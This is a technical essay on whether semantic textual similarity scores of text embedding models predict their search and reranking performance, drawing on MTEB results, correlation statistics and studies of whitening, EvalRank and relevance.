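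For Pearson correlation, the size of the effect has a standard formula, known as Thorndike Case 2. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* page gives it as a way to estimate the correlation in the full group from that in a selected group. Solved the other way round, it becomes

$$r=\frac{uR}{\sqrt{1-R^2+u^2R^2}}$$

where *R* is the correlation in the full group, *r* is the correlation in the selected group, and *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of the first test in the selected group divided by its spread in the full group. The formula assumes a straight-line relation with equal scatter along the whole line.

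Suppose that the Pearson correlation between STS and search is 0.83 across a wide range of models, and that the models on a developer's shortlist have only 30% of the original spread in STS scores. Then

$$r=\frac{0.3\times 0.83}{\sqrt{1-0.689+0.09\times 0.689}}=\frac{0.249}{0.611}\approx 0.41$$

With half of the original spread the correlation would be 0.60, and with a tenth it would be 0.15.

MTEB's table lets us check the formula. Across all 31 models, the Pearson correlation between STS and retrieval is 0.71, and the standard deviation of the STS averages is 7.7 points. Without the five models with the lowest STS scores, the standard deviation falls to 2.8 points, or 36% of the original. The formula then predicts a Pearson correlation of 0.34, and the actual correlation is 0.30. Range restriction alone can therefore explain most of the drop in Pearson correlation.

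Spearman correlation has the same problem, though there is no equally simple formula for it. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) tested programs that predict how listeners will rate sound quality and found that both Pearson and Spearman correlations changed substantially when the evaluation covered only part of the quality range.

A low correlation within a selected group therefore doesn't show that the test was useless for selecting it. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* notes that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to assume otherwise. Researchers had judged entrance exams by how well they predicted the ranking of the students who got in, although the exams were meant to keep the others out. Similarly, STS scores may be good enough to rule out averaged word vectors but no help in choosing between two strong encoders. A developer with a shortlist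 of strong encoders needs to know the correlation within that shortlist.

### How picking the top ten can produce a negative correlation

Range restriction can pull a correlation towards zero, but in the simple case above it can't make the correlation negative. The correlation of -0.65 for the ten best models overall needs another explanation. In 33 of the 45 pairs among those ten models, the one with the better STS average was worse at retrieval.

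This is partly because of how the ten models were selected. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes direct restriction, which selects people on the predictor itself, from indirect restriction, which selects them on another variable that is usually related to it. Picking the ten best models by STS score is direct restriction, while picking them by MTEB average, which includes both the STS and retrieval scores, is indirect. A model with a modest STS score can make the top ten by average only if it does well on other tasks, and retrieval is the largest category, with 15 of the 56 datasets. Similarly, a model that is poor at retrieval needs high scores on STS or other tasks. This selection removes models that are weak at both STS and retrieval, so there looks to be a trade-off between the two among the models that remain.

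*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) describes the same pattern in university admissions. If a department admits students with low test scores only when they show strength in some other way, the test will seem to predict little among admitted students. Its simulations also show that selecting on the outcome, not just on the predictor, can distort a correlation.

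The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten models, and its interval runs from -0.92 to 0.04. But the top of a leaderboard sorted by overall average is a group selected in the same way, so someone reading it may think STS and retrieval conflict more than they do.

### Search specialists and everything else

Abe and colleagues found 0.83, while MTEB gives 0.41. A likely reason for the difference is that the MTEB group contains 11 models trained mainly for search: four sizes of GTR, five SGPT models trained on MS MARCO, Contriever, and coCondenser. The group of Abe and colleagues seems to have contained no such models. Range restriction doesn't explain the difference, since both groups range from word vectors to strong encoders.

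Separating the 11 search models from the other 20 changes the picture completely:

| Models included | Number | STS and retrieval | STS and reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly for search | 11 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| All others | 20 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Both together | 31 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Within each group, STS predicts retrieval about as well as it did for Abe and colleagues. Mixing the groups hides this relationship because search models retrieve far better than other models with the same STS score. For example, OpenAI's Ada Similarity model and the largest GTR model have similar STS averages (78.60 and 78.38), but their retrieval averages are 18.36 and 48.48. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern holds within groups but weakens or reverses in the combined data.

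SGPT gives a cleaner example because its developer trained models of the same design on different data. The developer trained the "nli" versions on sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, and the "msmarco" versions on search queries and passages. The numbers are counts of parameters, the values that training adjusts, in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Model | STS | Retrieval |
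|---|---|---|
| SGPT-125M-nli | 74.71 | 20.90 |
| SGPT-5.8B-nli | 80.53 | 32.34 |
| SGPT-125M-msmarco | 73.41 | 37.04 |
| SGPT-5.8B-msmarco | 78.10 | 50.25 |

For either kind of training data, the larger model is better at both STS and retrieval. At either size, the nli version is better at STS and the msmarco version is better at retrieval. The rank correlation across all four models is zero. GTR and ST5 (Sentence-T5), two families that share a base model, show a similar pattern. The correlation is 0.8 within each family but -0.57 across all eight models.

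The split into 11 and 20 involves some judgement. For instance, the MiniLM and MPNet models were trained on a broad mixture of data meant to suit any use, and here they count among the 20. That group also includes the five weakest models on STS, but the result does not depend on them alone. Without them, the group's correlation between STS and retrieval scores falls from 0.81 to 0.65, still far above the 0.03 for all 26 stronger models.

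These correlations suggest that STS predicts search performance better within one training method than across methods, which the TSDAE comparison was too small to test. STS scores can therefore help when comparing two encoders with similar training. But if only one encoder was trained on search data, the one with the higher STS score can easily be worse at search.

### Does STS add anything to knowing the model's size?

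The high correlations within groups could also be due to model size. Muennighoff and colleagues found that performance on MTEB rises strongly with model size. If larger models are better at everything, STS and retrieval scores will rise together even if skill at one has no bearing on the other. The four SGPT models trained on MS MARCO and built on English GPT models have 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 5.8 billion parameters. Their STS and retrieval scores both rise in that order, so STS scores predict their retrieval ranking no better than size does.

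This kind of confounding affects any measure that improves with model size. For example, *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) tests whether a measure called neighbourhood retention predicts MTEB scores. On one of its datasets, the two are strongly related apart from a single outlier, but the largest models also score highest on both.

One can adjust for size with a partial correlation. With *x* for STS, *y* for retrieval and *z* for size, it is

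$$\rho_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

A partial rank correlation estimates how closely STS and retrieval ranks move together after removing the part of each that model size ranks predict. This requires a group of models with known sizes, and a 2026 study provides a much more recent one.

### Encoders in 2026

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee, 2026) compares embedding models with large language models on 37 tasks from the MTEB family. The 26 embedding models range from 118 million to 14 billion parameters and include recent families such as Qwen3-Embedding, F2LLM-v2 and Jina-v5. The STS average covers ten datasets, largely the same as in 2022 but with more languages. The retrieval average covers six: Indian legal statutes, consumer contracts, financial questions, public health questions, French reading comprehension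 and Danish social media posts. There is no reranking category.

Across the 26 models, the rank correlation between STS and retrieval scores is 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.89. It is 0.43 among the ten models with the best overall scores and 0.41 among the eleven with the best STS scores, where two models tie for tenth place.

Two of the 26 results look wrong. E5-Mistral and GritLM have STS averages of 49.8 and 55.1, below the 61.85 scored by averaged GloVe vectors on the English datasets in 2022. Their retrieval averages are 20.6 and 6.1, while every other model scores at least 35. But in *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on a large multilingual suite, and these two came second and third overall, with GritLM the best at retrieval. The most likely explanation is that the 2026 study ran them incorrectly.

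Two such outliers raise the Pearson correlation from 0.69 to 0.91. They raise the Spearman correlation less, from 0.67 to 0.74, because it depends only on the models' ranks and not on how far the two models' scores fall below the rest.

Even 0.67 is well above the 0.41 from 2022. One reason may be that few recent encoders are pure specialists, since most developers now train on large mixtures of data for many tasks. Another may be that the retrieval tests used small collections. El Assadi and colleagues kept each collection to between 82 and 415 documents so that language models could read all of it at once. That is fewer than the 1,000 candidates in a single MS MARCO reranking list. The score is Recall@1, the share of the relevant documents that the model ranks first. Picking the best text out of a few hundred is more like reranking than like searching millions of documents, and STS predicted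 reranking better than retrieval in 2022.

There are still large misses. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranks 7th on STS and 20th on retrieval. SFR-Embedding-2 ranks 23rd on STS and 10th on retrieval.

The strongest models also have very similar overall scores. *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*, a guide by Future AGI, which sells evaluation tools, lists seven of the top ten models on MTEB's English leaderboard as of 14 October 2026. Their mean scores over all tasks range from 73.30 to 75.98, whereas the overall averages in the 2022 table ranged from 33.63 to 59.51. If the leaders' STS scores are as close together as their overall scores, range restriction will make STS a weak predictor of how they rank on retrieval.

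As for size, the 24 models without the two outliers give these rank correlations:

| Pair of measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| STS and retrieval | 0.67 |
| Number of parameters and retrieval | 0.81 |
| Number of parameters and STS | 0.43 |
| STS and retrieval, adjusted for number of parameters | 0.61 |

In this group, the number of parameters predicts retrieval better than the STS score does. But adjusting for size only lowers the correlation between STS and retrieval from 0.67 to 0.61, so STS carries information that size does not. The adjustment doesn't account for differences in training data, and related models, such as the five sizes of F2LLM-v2, are not independent evidence.

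*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026), a practical guide, argues instead that the training objective matters more for retrieval than size does. It cites LaBSE and a multilingual MPNet model, two older models trained to match sentences, which retrieve poorly despite competitive similarity scores. The 2022 table supports this view for encoders of their generation. SGPT-125M-msmarco scores 4.7 points higher on retrieval than SGPT-5.8B-nli, although it is 46 times smaller and scores 7.1 points lower on STS.

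## Why can an encoder do well on sentence pairs and badly on search?

The two kinds of SGPT model were trained on different data, which probably explains most of the difference in how well they search. But STS scores and search scores can also diverge because evaluators calculate them differently. Even if human similarity ratings matched relevance perfectly, so that a searcher always wanted the text with the highest rating, an encoder could do well on one measure and badly on the other, as a few invented examples show.

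### Comparing scores across queries

Take two queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant candidate.

| Pair | Human rating | Cosine | Rank by rating | Rank by cosine | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query A and its relevant text | 5 | 0.60 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Query A and its irrelevant text | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Query B and its relevant text | 4 | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Query B and its irrelevant text | 0 | 0.90 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

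The encoder ranks each query's relevant text first, so MRR, MAP and nDCG@10 all have a perfect score of 1. But the squared rank differences add up to 10, so the STS score, measured by Spearman correlation, is 1 - (6 × 10)/(4 × 15) = 0, which is no better than chance.

The Spearman correlation is below 1 because both of query B's scores are high. Subtracting 0.43 from each would give 0.52 and 0.47 and raise the correlation to 1. This would not change the search results, because a search engine compares scores only within a query, while STS also compares them across queries.

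A search measure can also include this requirement. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), whose experiments mostly involve images, pools the pairs from all queries into one list and calculates average precision once. In the example here, that list runs relevant, irrelevant, relevant, irrelevant, so the result is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83, compared with a MAP of 1.

Many search encoders learn from a contrastive loss, a number that training tries to reduce and that falls when a query's relevant text scores higher than the irrelevant ones. For one query, it is

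$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{s^-}e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

where *s⁺* is the score of the relevant text, each *s⁻* is the score of an irrelevant text, and τ is a constant. Adding the same amount *g* to all of the query's scores multiplies every term by the same factor, *e* to the power *g*/τ, which cancels out. Sheikholeslami, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing What Matters*, use this to prove that the loss puts no limit on how badly scores for different queries line up. With large enough random shifts, comparing one query's relevant text with another query's irrelevant text becomes little better than a coin toss, while the loss stays the same.

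In their illustration, the passage that answers a question about the seasons scores 0.82, but irrelevant passages for "Why is the sky blue?", including one on the colours of sunset, score higher.

The proof shows what the loss allows, which may differ from what real encoders do. An encoder can't shift each query's scores freely, because cosines can't exceed 1 and each text has a single embedding that affects all its comparisons. Contrastive training is also compatible with good STS scores. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six encoders on the STS-B test pairs. E5, a contrastively trained model widely used for search, had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.864. The other five scored between 0.813 and 0.861.

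### High cosines are a different problem

Some encoders give high cosines to almost everything. This problem is more visible than shifts between queries, and people sometimes confuse the two. In Tacheny's test, 17.5% of the STS-B pairs had a cosine of at least 0.8 with one encoder and 84.5% with another. Human raters gave 24.5% of the pairs a 4 or higher, the equivalent point on their scale.

If an encoder adds 0.3 to every cosine, the order of the pairs stays the same, and so do the Spearman correlation and the search results. Tacheny corrected the cosines by fitting an increasing function for each encoder that converts them to the scale of human ratings. Before the correction, 29.0% to 73.4% of the pairs scoring above the 0.8 threshold were truly similar, depending on the encoder. After it, 78.9% to 85.9% were, although the order of the pairs had barely changed.

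In *STS (Semantic Textual Similarity) results*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user JoannaSapiecha reported that an embedding model from the company Jina had worse STS results than some Sentence-BERT models, and that its cosines never fell below 0.5. The reply was that absolute scores have no meaning and that one can only compare scores for the same query. High cosines alone could not have caused the poor STS results. But if the reply is right that scores for different queries are not comparable, we would expect poor STS results, and the model could still be good at search.

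Some retrievers learn better when training ignores the absolute values of the scores. *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026) trains small encoders to imitate a large encoder's scores for a query and 32 candidates. A loss that ignores the shift and scale of each query's scores worked better than the usual losses, which depend on scale. The large encoder gave the irrelevant candidates nearly identical scores, so the usual losses mostly taught the small encoders to reproduce that narrow range instead of the order of the candidates.

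Comparable scores do matter when a system applies one threshold to all queries, for example to merge duplicate records, reuse a stored answer for a new question, or return nothing when a collection holds no relevant text. STS tests whether scores are comparable across sentence pairs, which MRR and nDCG@10 don't measure.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues also tried a loss that compares each query's relevant text with the irrelevant texts of other queries. In runs with MiniLM, a small model, this loss made scores more comparable across queries but did not improve search. The probability that a relevant text outscores an irrelevant one, when the two may belong to different queries, rose from 0.88–0.92 to 0.96–0.97. MRR was 0.54–0.56 with the ordinary loss and 0.53–0.54 with the new one. However, the paper reports small gains in average MRR on collections that the models had not seen in training.

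### One slip near the top

Even with a single query, the two measures can disagree. Suppose that a query has ten candidates and only the best one is relevant. Here are three ways in which an encoder could get the order wrong:

| Error | Spearman correlation | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| The best candidate slips to third place | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| The eighth-best candidate slips to tenth place | 0.96 | 1.00 |
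| The best candidate comes first, but the other nine are in reverse order | -0.45 | 1.00 |

In each of the first two rows, one candidate drops two places and two others move up one. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, so both correlations are 1 - (6 × 6)/(10 × 99) = 0.96. Only the drop at the top of the ranking affects the search score. In the last row, the encoder misplaces almost every candidate except the one the searcher needs.

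The STS-B test set has so many lower-rated pairs that their order matters a great deal. If 24.5% of its 1,379 pairs have a rating of 4 or more, there are about 338 such pairs and 1,041 others. One can pick two pairs to compare in about 950,000 ways:

- In 57% of these comparisons, both pairs have a rating below 4.
- In 37%, one pair has a rating of 4 or more and the other does not.
- In 6%, both have a rating of 4 or more.

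Spearman correlation depends on all three groups, but if a rating of 4 or more counted as relevant, a search would depend only on comparisons in the middle group that share a query.

Real encoders rarely make errors as lopsided as those in the table. An encoder that orders distant pairs well will often also separate close pairs from distant ones, which may be why STS and search scores correlate across a wide range of models.

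Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues (2024), in *Space Decomposition for Sentence Embedding*, build the boundary at 4 into a model called MixSP, which predicts whether a pair scores from 4 to 5 or below 4, then processes it with a part of the network reserved for that range. Adding MixSP to a BERT-based version of SimCSE raised the average correlation on three STS test sets from 69.74 to 85.39.

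The boundary accounts for only part of this gain. Another model, which blends the outputs of several such parts and has no labels for the two ranges, scored 81.09. MixSP also processes both sentences together, as a cross-encoder does, so it can rerank a shortlist but cannot search a collection of stored embeddings.

### When relevant texts are rare

Similar pairs are common in STS datasets, but relevant texts are rare in a search collection, where even a tiny error rate can produce many errors.

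Suppose that an encoder, with some cut-off on the cosine, accepts 90% of relevant texts and 0.1% of irrelevant ones. Its precision depends on *p*, the share of all texts that are relevant:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.001\,(1-p)}$$

If an encoder accepts 90% of relevant texts and 0.1% of irrelevant ones, its precision depends on how many of the texts are relevant. If half are relevant, precision is 0.9/0.901, or 99.9%. If only 10 in a million are relevant, the encoder accepts 9 of them and about 1,000 irrelevant texts, so precision is 9/1,009, or about 0.9%. To reach 50% precision, it would have to accept irrelevant texts about 110 times less often.

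STS would hardly reveal such a problem. With the same error rate, the encoder would wrongly accept about one of the 1,041 STS-B test pairs rated below 4. Doubling the error rate would add one more mistake on STS-B, but 1,000 more in the collection of a million texts.

A search engine ranks texts instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the quality of its results also depends on where the 1,000 irrelevant texts rank. If they all score below the nine relevant texts that the encoder accepts, the first nine results will be relevant. If just ten of them score above all the relevant texts, nDCG@10 will be 0.

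The figure of 10 in a million is realistic. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) counts all possible pairs in two datasets. About 1 pair in 50,000 is a match in WikiQA, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, and about 1 in 200,000 is a match in a set of questions from the website Quora. At the error rates above, precision would be 1.8% on WikiQA and 0.4% on the Quora questions. The usual test sets for these tasks contain far fewer non-matching pairs, chosen by simple rules. In the WikiQA test set, 6% of the pairs match.

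Wang, Reimers and Gurevych gave this rarity as one reason to distrust STS, but relevant texts are not rare in two of their own search datasets. On average, 5.4 of the 20 candidates are relevant in the AskUbuntu test set and about 5 of 30 in SciDocs, compared with 1.1 of about 39,000 in CQADupStack. A reranking test can thus be much closer to STS than to retrieval in how common relevant texts are. This may be another reason STS scores in MTEB's 2022 table correlate more strongly with reranking than with retrieval.

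### Turning STS into a search test

If the scoring method matters this much, STS data might be more useful when scored as a search. Wang and colleagues tested this on two datasets, STS-B and the newer STR, using EvalRank, the STS replacement they proposed in *Just Rank*. STR's annotators compared sentence pairs with one another instead of rating each pair on a scale.

EvalRank works as follows:

1. Take the quarter of the pairs with the highest ratings in each dataset. Counting both directions, this gives 6,989 pairs of a query and its partner.
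2. Use all the sentences in the two datasets, 24,957 in total, as the collection.
3. For each query, sort the collection by cosine similarity and record the position of the partner.
4. Calculate the MRR, or the share of queries whose partner comes first or in the top three.

They ran it on 67 models, of which 38 average word vectors and 29 are neural networks. They then checked how well the resulting ranking of models matched the ranking on other tasks. For three of these tasks, they also reported results for each dataset on its own. Two of the three ask whether a film review is positive or negative (MR and SST2), and one asks why a scientific paper cites another (SciCite). These are the rank correlations:

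| Score used to rank the models | MR | SST2 | SciCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B, usual Spearman score | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| STS-B pairs scored as a search (MRR) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| STR, usual Spearman score | -0.08 | -0.16 | -0.14 |
| STR pairs scored as a search (MRR) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The change is most striking for STR, whose usual score had a slight negative correlation with performance on these tasks but predicted it well when the same data was scored as a search.

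With 67 models, the 95% intervals for MR are about 0.24 to 0.64 for the usual STS-B score and 0.61 to 0.85 for the search version. The true uncertainty is larger because 33 of the models are modified copies of others. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the scoring method, because the search version seems to use sentences from all of STS-B, while the usual score uses only the 1,379 test pairs.

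A bigger limitation is that every downstream task in this experiment was classification. Scoring STS pairs as a search gave a better guide to classification performance. The experiment did not test whether it also gives a better guide to search performance, though that seems natural.

One result suggests caution about EvalRank, which gives plain BERT a higher MRR (68.01) than Sentence-BERT (64.12). On real forum searches, Wang, Reimers and Gurevych found that Sentence-BERT did better, scoring 53.4 to plain BERT's 48.5 on AskUbuntu and 11.8 to 6.5 on CQADupStack. The two papers used different versions of both models, so the comparison is rough. But the usual STS-B score, unlike EvalRank, puts Sentence-BERT ahead, as the forum searches do.

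### Raising the STS score without retraining

The 33 modified copies come from three methods of spreading embeddings more evenly through the space. Of these copies, 19 are averages of word vectors with their strongest common direction removed. Another 11 come from whitening and 3 from a method called BERT-flow. BERT's embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts get high cosines. Whitening needs only a sample of embeddings and their average μ. As Jung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval*, write it, each embedding *x* becomes

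$$z=(x-\mu)\,U\,\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

The calculation first subtracts the average. Multiplying by *U* then rotates the space so that the embeddings vary independently along each axis, and the last factor rescales every axis to the same spread. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, -1) have a cosine of 99/101 = 0.98. If the sample's average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, -1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of -1. Unlike Tacheny's correction, whitening can therefore change the order of pairs.

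BERT-flow has the same aim, but it trains a small neural network to map the embeddings onto a bell-shaped distribution and leaves BERT unchanged.

Whitening and BERT-flow can both raise STS scores considerably. In *WhiteningBERT* (2021), whitening raised BERT's STS-B score from 59.05 to 68.72. *SimCSE++* (2023) reports that BERT's average over seven STS datasets rose from 56.70 to 66.28 with whitening and to 66.55 with BERT-flow. But in the same paper, SimCSE's average fell from 76.25 to 69.93 with whitening and to 72.24 with BERT-flow. SimCSE's contrastive training already spreads embeddings out, so the two methods probably had little left to correct.

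Wang and colleagues regard processing methods such as whitening as overfitted to STS. When they compared sentence embeddings with and without this kind of processing, the processed version always scored higher on STS-B, but it scored higher in only 36% of comparisons on MR and 12% on SST2. On EvalRank, whitening BERT embeddings reduced the share of queries whose paired sentence ranked first from 51.70% to 46.54%.

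The gains also depend on how the vectors are compared. When Wang and colleagues replaced cosine with a measure based on the straight-line distance between embeddings, neither whitening nor BERT-flow beat plain BERT on STS-B. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues had already shown in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019) that changing the comparison alone can change STS scores. When they compared averaged word vectors by the rank correlation between their entries instead of by cosine, these simple vectors rivalled much more complex encoders.

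Wang and colleagues split STS-B into four overlapping bands of human ratings and tested 3,000 pairs from each to see where whitening helps. Whitening and BERT-flow improved the ranking mainly among less similar pairs, such as those rated 0 to 2, while Sentence-BERT and SimCSE improved it in every band. Wang and colleagues believe applications depend more on similar pairs, and conclude that this is why whitening helps so little outside STS.

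Removing the modified models strengthened STS-B's correlations with only some tasks, which suggests that those models were not the main reason the correlations were weak. With only the 34 unmodified models included, the correlation between STS-B and MR rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49. For MPQA, which involves judging whether short phrases express positive or negative opinions, it rose from 0.21 to 0.63.

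### Do similar or dissimilar pairs matter more for search?

Whitening looks better in results from actual searches. Jung and colleagues applied it to RepBERT, an encoder already trained for search, and measured nDCG@10 on three reranking tests. They whitened either the token vectors before combining them or, as in most work on STS, the finished embedding.

| Collection | No whitening | Token vectors whitened | Finished embedding whitened |
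|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.330 | 0.388 | 0.406 |
| Robust04 | 0.344 | 0.373 | 0.347 |
| ClueWeb09b | 0.193 | 0.237 | 0.219 |

Whitening helped in all six cases, though the gain was negligible in one. Jung and colleagues replaced RepBERT's usual similarity measure with cosine, so the gains might differ for the original RepBERT.

BERT-flow also helped with search when Wang, Reimers and Gurevych applied it to plain BERT, using text from each target domain. The score rose from 48.5 to 53.7 on AskUbuntu and from 6.5 to 9.2 on CQADupStack, but hardly changed on SciDocs. In their set-up, BERT-flow raised the STS-B score by less than two points.

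If whitening helps mainly with dissimilar pairs and also helps with search, dissimilar pairs must matter for search. This fits the 2016 experiment, in which Reimers and colleagues found that F1 on dissimilar pairs predicted success at finding related articles much better than F1 on similar pairs did.

EvalRank tests dissimilar pairs as well as similar ones. It selects only highly similar pairs, but it ranks each partner against nearly 25,000 other sentences, most of them unrelated to the query, so an encoder that gives high scores to unrelated sentences will do badly. Like F1 on dissimilar pairs, EvalRank doesn't measure how the encoder orders dissimilar pairs among themselves.

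The two results are compatible if search performance depends on how well an encoder separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. An encoder can fail at this by scoring relevant texts too low or irrelevant texts too high, and a test that covers only one end of the scale may miss one of these errors. The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because the 2016 experiment was small and the EvalRank experiment included no search task other than EvalRank itself.

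## Is similarity in meaning the same as relevance to a query?

The text most similar to a query is often not what the searcher wants, although the examples in the previous section assumed that it always is. For the question "How long should I boil an egg?", the closest match in meaning is a paraphrase such as "What is the boiling time for an egg?" STS raters would give this pair a 5, but the paraphrase doesn't answer the question. A useful passage might read "Soft yolks take about six minutes and firm ones ten." Raters would probably give that passage a 1 or a 2, because it shares almost no words with the question and adds facts that the question lacks.

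The paraphrase's high score does no harm if the collection contains only passages, because no paraphrase is there to outrank the answer. An encoder can place the two questions very close together and still place the answer closer to them than any other passage. But texts that resemble the question without answering it are a problem. For example, an encoder that measured only sameness of meaning would rank "Many people wonder how long to boil an egg" first.

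### Similar, related and relevant

*What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?* (Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad, 2021) defines two sentences as similar if one paraphrases the other or follows from it. Relatedness is broader and covers anything the two have in common, such as a topic. For example, the words "doctor" and "physician" are similar, while "surgeon" and "scalpel" are only related. A sentence about a lemon tree next to a house is closely related to one about a boy who enjoyed reading under the lemon tree, but neither paraphrases the other.

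Relevance depends on what the searcher is trying to do. A forum moderator looking for duplicate posts wants the other wording of the egg question, while a cook wants the number of minutes. Relevance also has a direction, since the passage answers the question and not the reverse, but cosine similarity stays the same when the two embeddings are swapped. Some developers address this by marking each text's role. The SGPT models trained on MS MARCO add one marker to queries and another to documents, so the same sentence has a different embedding in each role.

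Search is symmetric if the query and the target are the same kind of text, and asymmetric if they are different kinds, such as a question and a passage. STS is symmetric. Muennighoff and colleagues regard retrieval as the one asymmetric category in MTEB, although they note that the Quora retrieval task is largely symmetric.

### From duplicate questions to counter-arguments

If the difference between similarity and relevance matters, STS scores should predict performance better on search tasks that more closely resemble STS. MTEB includes tasks that resemble STS to varying degrees.

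Finding duplicate questions is the retrieval task closest to judging similarity in meaning. One Stack Overflow query is about a Java launch error, "selection does not contain a main type", and the correct match is a question about the same error message. A wrong candidate, "Selection Sort in Java", shares two words with the query but is about a different topic. AskUbuntu and Quora work the same way. In CQADupStack, the query is a single sentence, but the targets are whole forum posts, often 500 to 1,000 characters long.

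Finding related papers is even less like matching texts by meaning. In one SciDocs example, the query is the title "Discovering social circles in ego networks", and a correct match is a paper on benchmarks for detecting communities in graphs. The two papers do not say the same thing, and seeing the connection takes some knowledge of the field.

The task in MS MARCO is to find a passage that answers a query such as "botulinum definition", while in ArguAna it is to find the best counter-argument to a given argument. If the query is an argument that school uniforms reduce bullying, the target might be a paragraph with the claim that bullies find other things to mock. Both texts are arguments of similar length, so the task is symmetric in form, but the correct target is a rebuttal of the query.

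The table's first column of figures gives the rank correlation between STS average and score on each task over 27 of the 31 models in the 2022 results, including only the largest of the four ST5 models. The other two columns compare pairs of models with the same design and size, one trained with STS in mind and the other for search. A positive figure in these columns means the search model scored higher.

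| Task | Correlation with STS | SGPT-5.8B: search model's lead | GTR-XXL's lead over ST5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskUbuntu | 0.77 | 5.7 | -2.9 |
| Quora | 0.68 | -0.1 | 3.1 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| CQADupStack | 0.64 | 9.4 | -6.1 |
| SciDocs | 0.60 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| MS MARCO | 0.52 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| ArguAna | 0.47 | 16.3 | 13.9 |

The correlations fall in roughly the expected order. The SciDocs correlation would be 0.72 without SPECTER, which was trained on citations between scientific papers and so does far better on this task than expected from its STS score. The paired models show a sharper divide between tasks. The search model scores between 6.1 points below and 9.4 points above its counterpart on the first five tasks, and at least 13.9 points above it on the last two.

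This evidence is not conclusive. With 27 models, the 95% interval is 0.51 to 0.90 for AskUbuntu and 0.09 to 0.73 for ArguAna. Training data also affects the results. Both search models were trained on MS MARCO, which inflates their lead on it. On Natural Questions, another test that matches questions with passages, the SGPT search model leads by 27.8 points but GTR-XXL by only 4.4. MiniLM and MPNet were probably trained on parts of SciDocs. The clearest support comes from a single dataset, ArguAna, where the search models lead by a wide margin in both pairs without the direct advantage they have on MS MARCO.

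### When the link takes reasoning

Some relevant texts differ so much in meaning from the query that a searcher has to reason to see the connection. Suppose someone asks for a proof that among any 13 people, two were born in the same month. A helpful text would state the pigeonhole principle: if there are more objects than boxes, some box holds at least two. The text need not mention people, births or months.

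BRIGHT is a benchmark for queries of this kind, with questions from subjects such as biology and economics as well as coding and mathematics problems. According to the *CRE-T1 Preview Technical Report* (2026), BRIGHT distinguishes three levels of retrieval: matching words, matching meanings, and finding evidence through an unstated chain of reasoning. Most older benchmarks test only the first two levels.

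Good results on ordinary search do not carry over to BRIGHT. In *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-4B has an average nDCG@10 of 64.1 on ten English retrieval datasets from MTEB but only 16.3 on BRIGHT. Sentence-T5-XXL, which had the highest STS average in the 2022 table, scores 17.4 on BRIGHT. Its lead comes from one of BRIGHT's 12 parts, on the programming language Pony, where it scores 16.7 to Qwen's 1.9, and the two models are about level on the rest. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but here neither a top STS score nor strong ordinary retrieval went with a high score on BRIGHT.

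Results in *GEM* (2026) hint that the missing piece is reasoning about the query. BM25, a standard keyword search method, scores 14.8 on BRIGHT, but 26.5 when GPT-4 reasons about the query first. Even word matching can find many of the right texts once a language model has worked out what to look for. GEM itself, which combines text generation with embedding, scores 29.1, compared with 21.4 for a version of the same size trained only as an embedding model.

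Training a retriever for one kind of distant relevance does not guarantee that it will do well on another. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether retrievers can find earlier papers that would inspire a new research project. None of the models tuned for reasoning-heavy search beat the best general-purpose encoders on this task.

The relevance labels in search benchmarks may favour similarity. Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, call similarity a "short-sighted interpretation of relevance". They expected language models that judge relevance by reasoning to beat encoders on TREC-DL 2019, a standard passage retrieval test, but found no noticeable improvement. They then examined passages that the reasoning models had accepted but the human labels marked as irrelevant, and concluded that most of these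 labels were wrong because annotators had missed less direct connections. This may be right, but it is also a convenient explanation for a null result, and testing it would require new labels from people who don't know which system chose each passage.

### What the STS ratings mix together

Abdalla and colleagues point out that levels 1 (same topic) and 2 (some shared details) of the STS scale describe relatedness as well as similarity. The pair "then the captain was gone" and "then the captain came back" has an average rating of 0.8. That low score makes sense for similarity, but the sentences are clearly related, and someone searching for news of the captain might want both.

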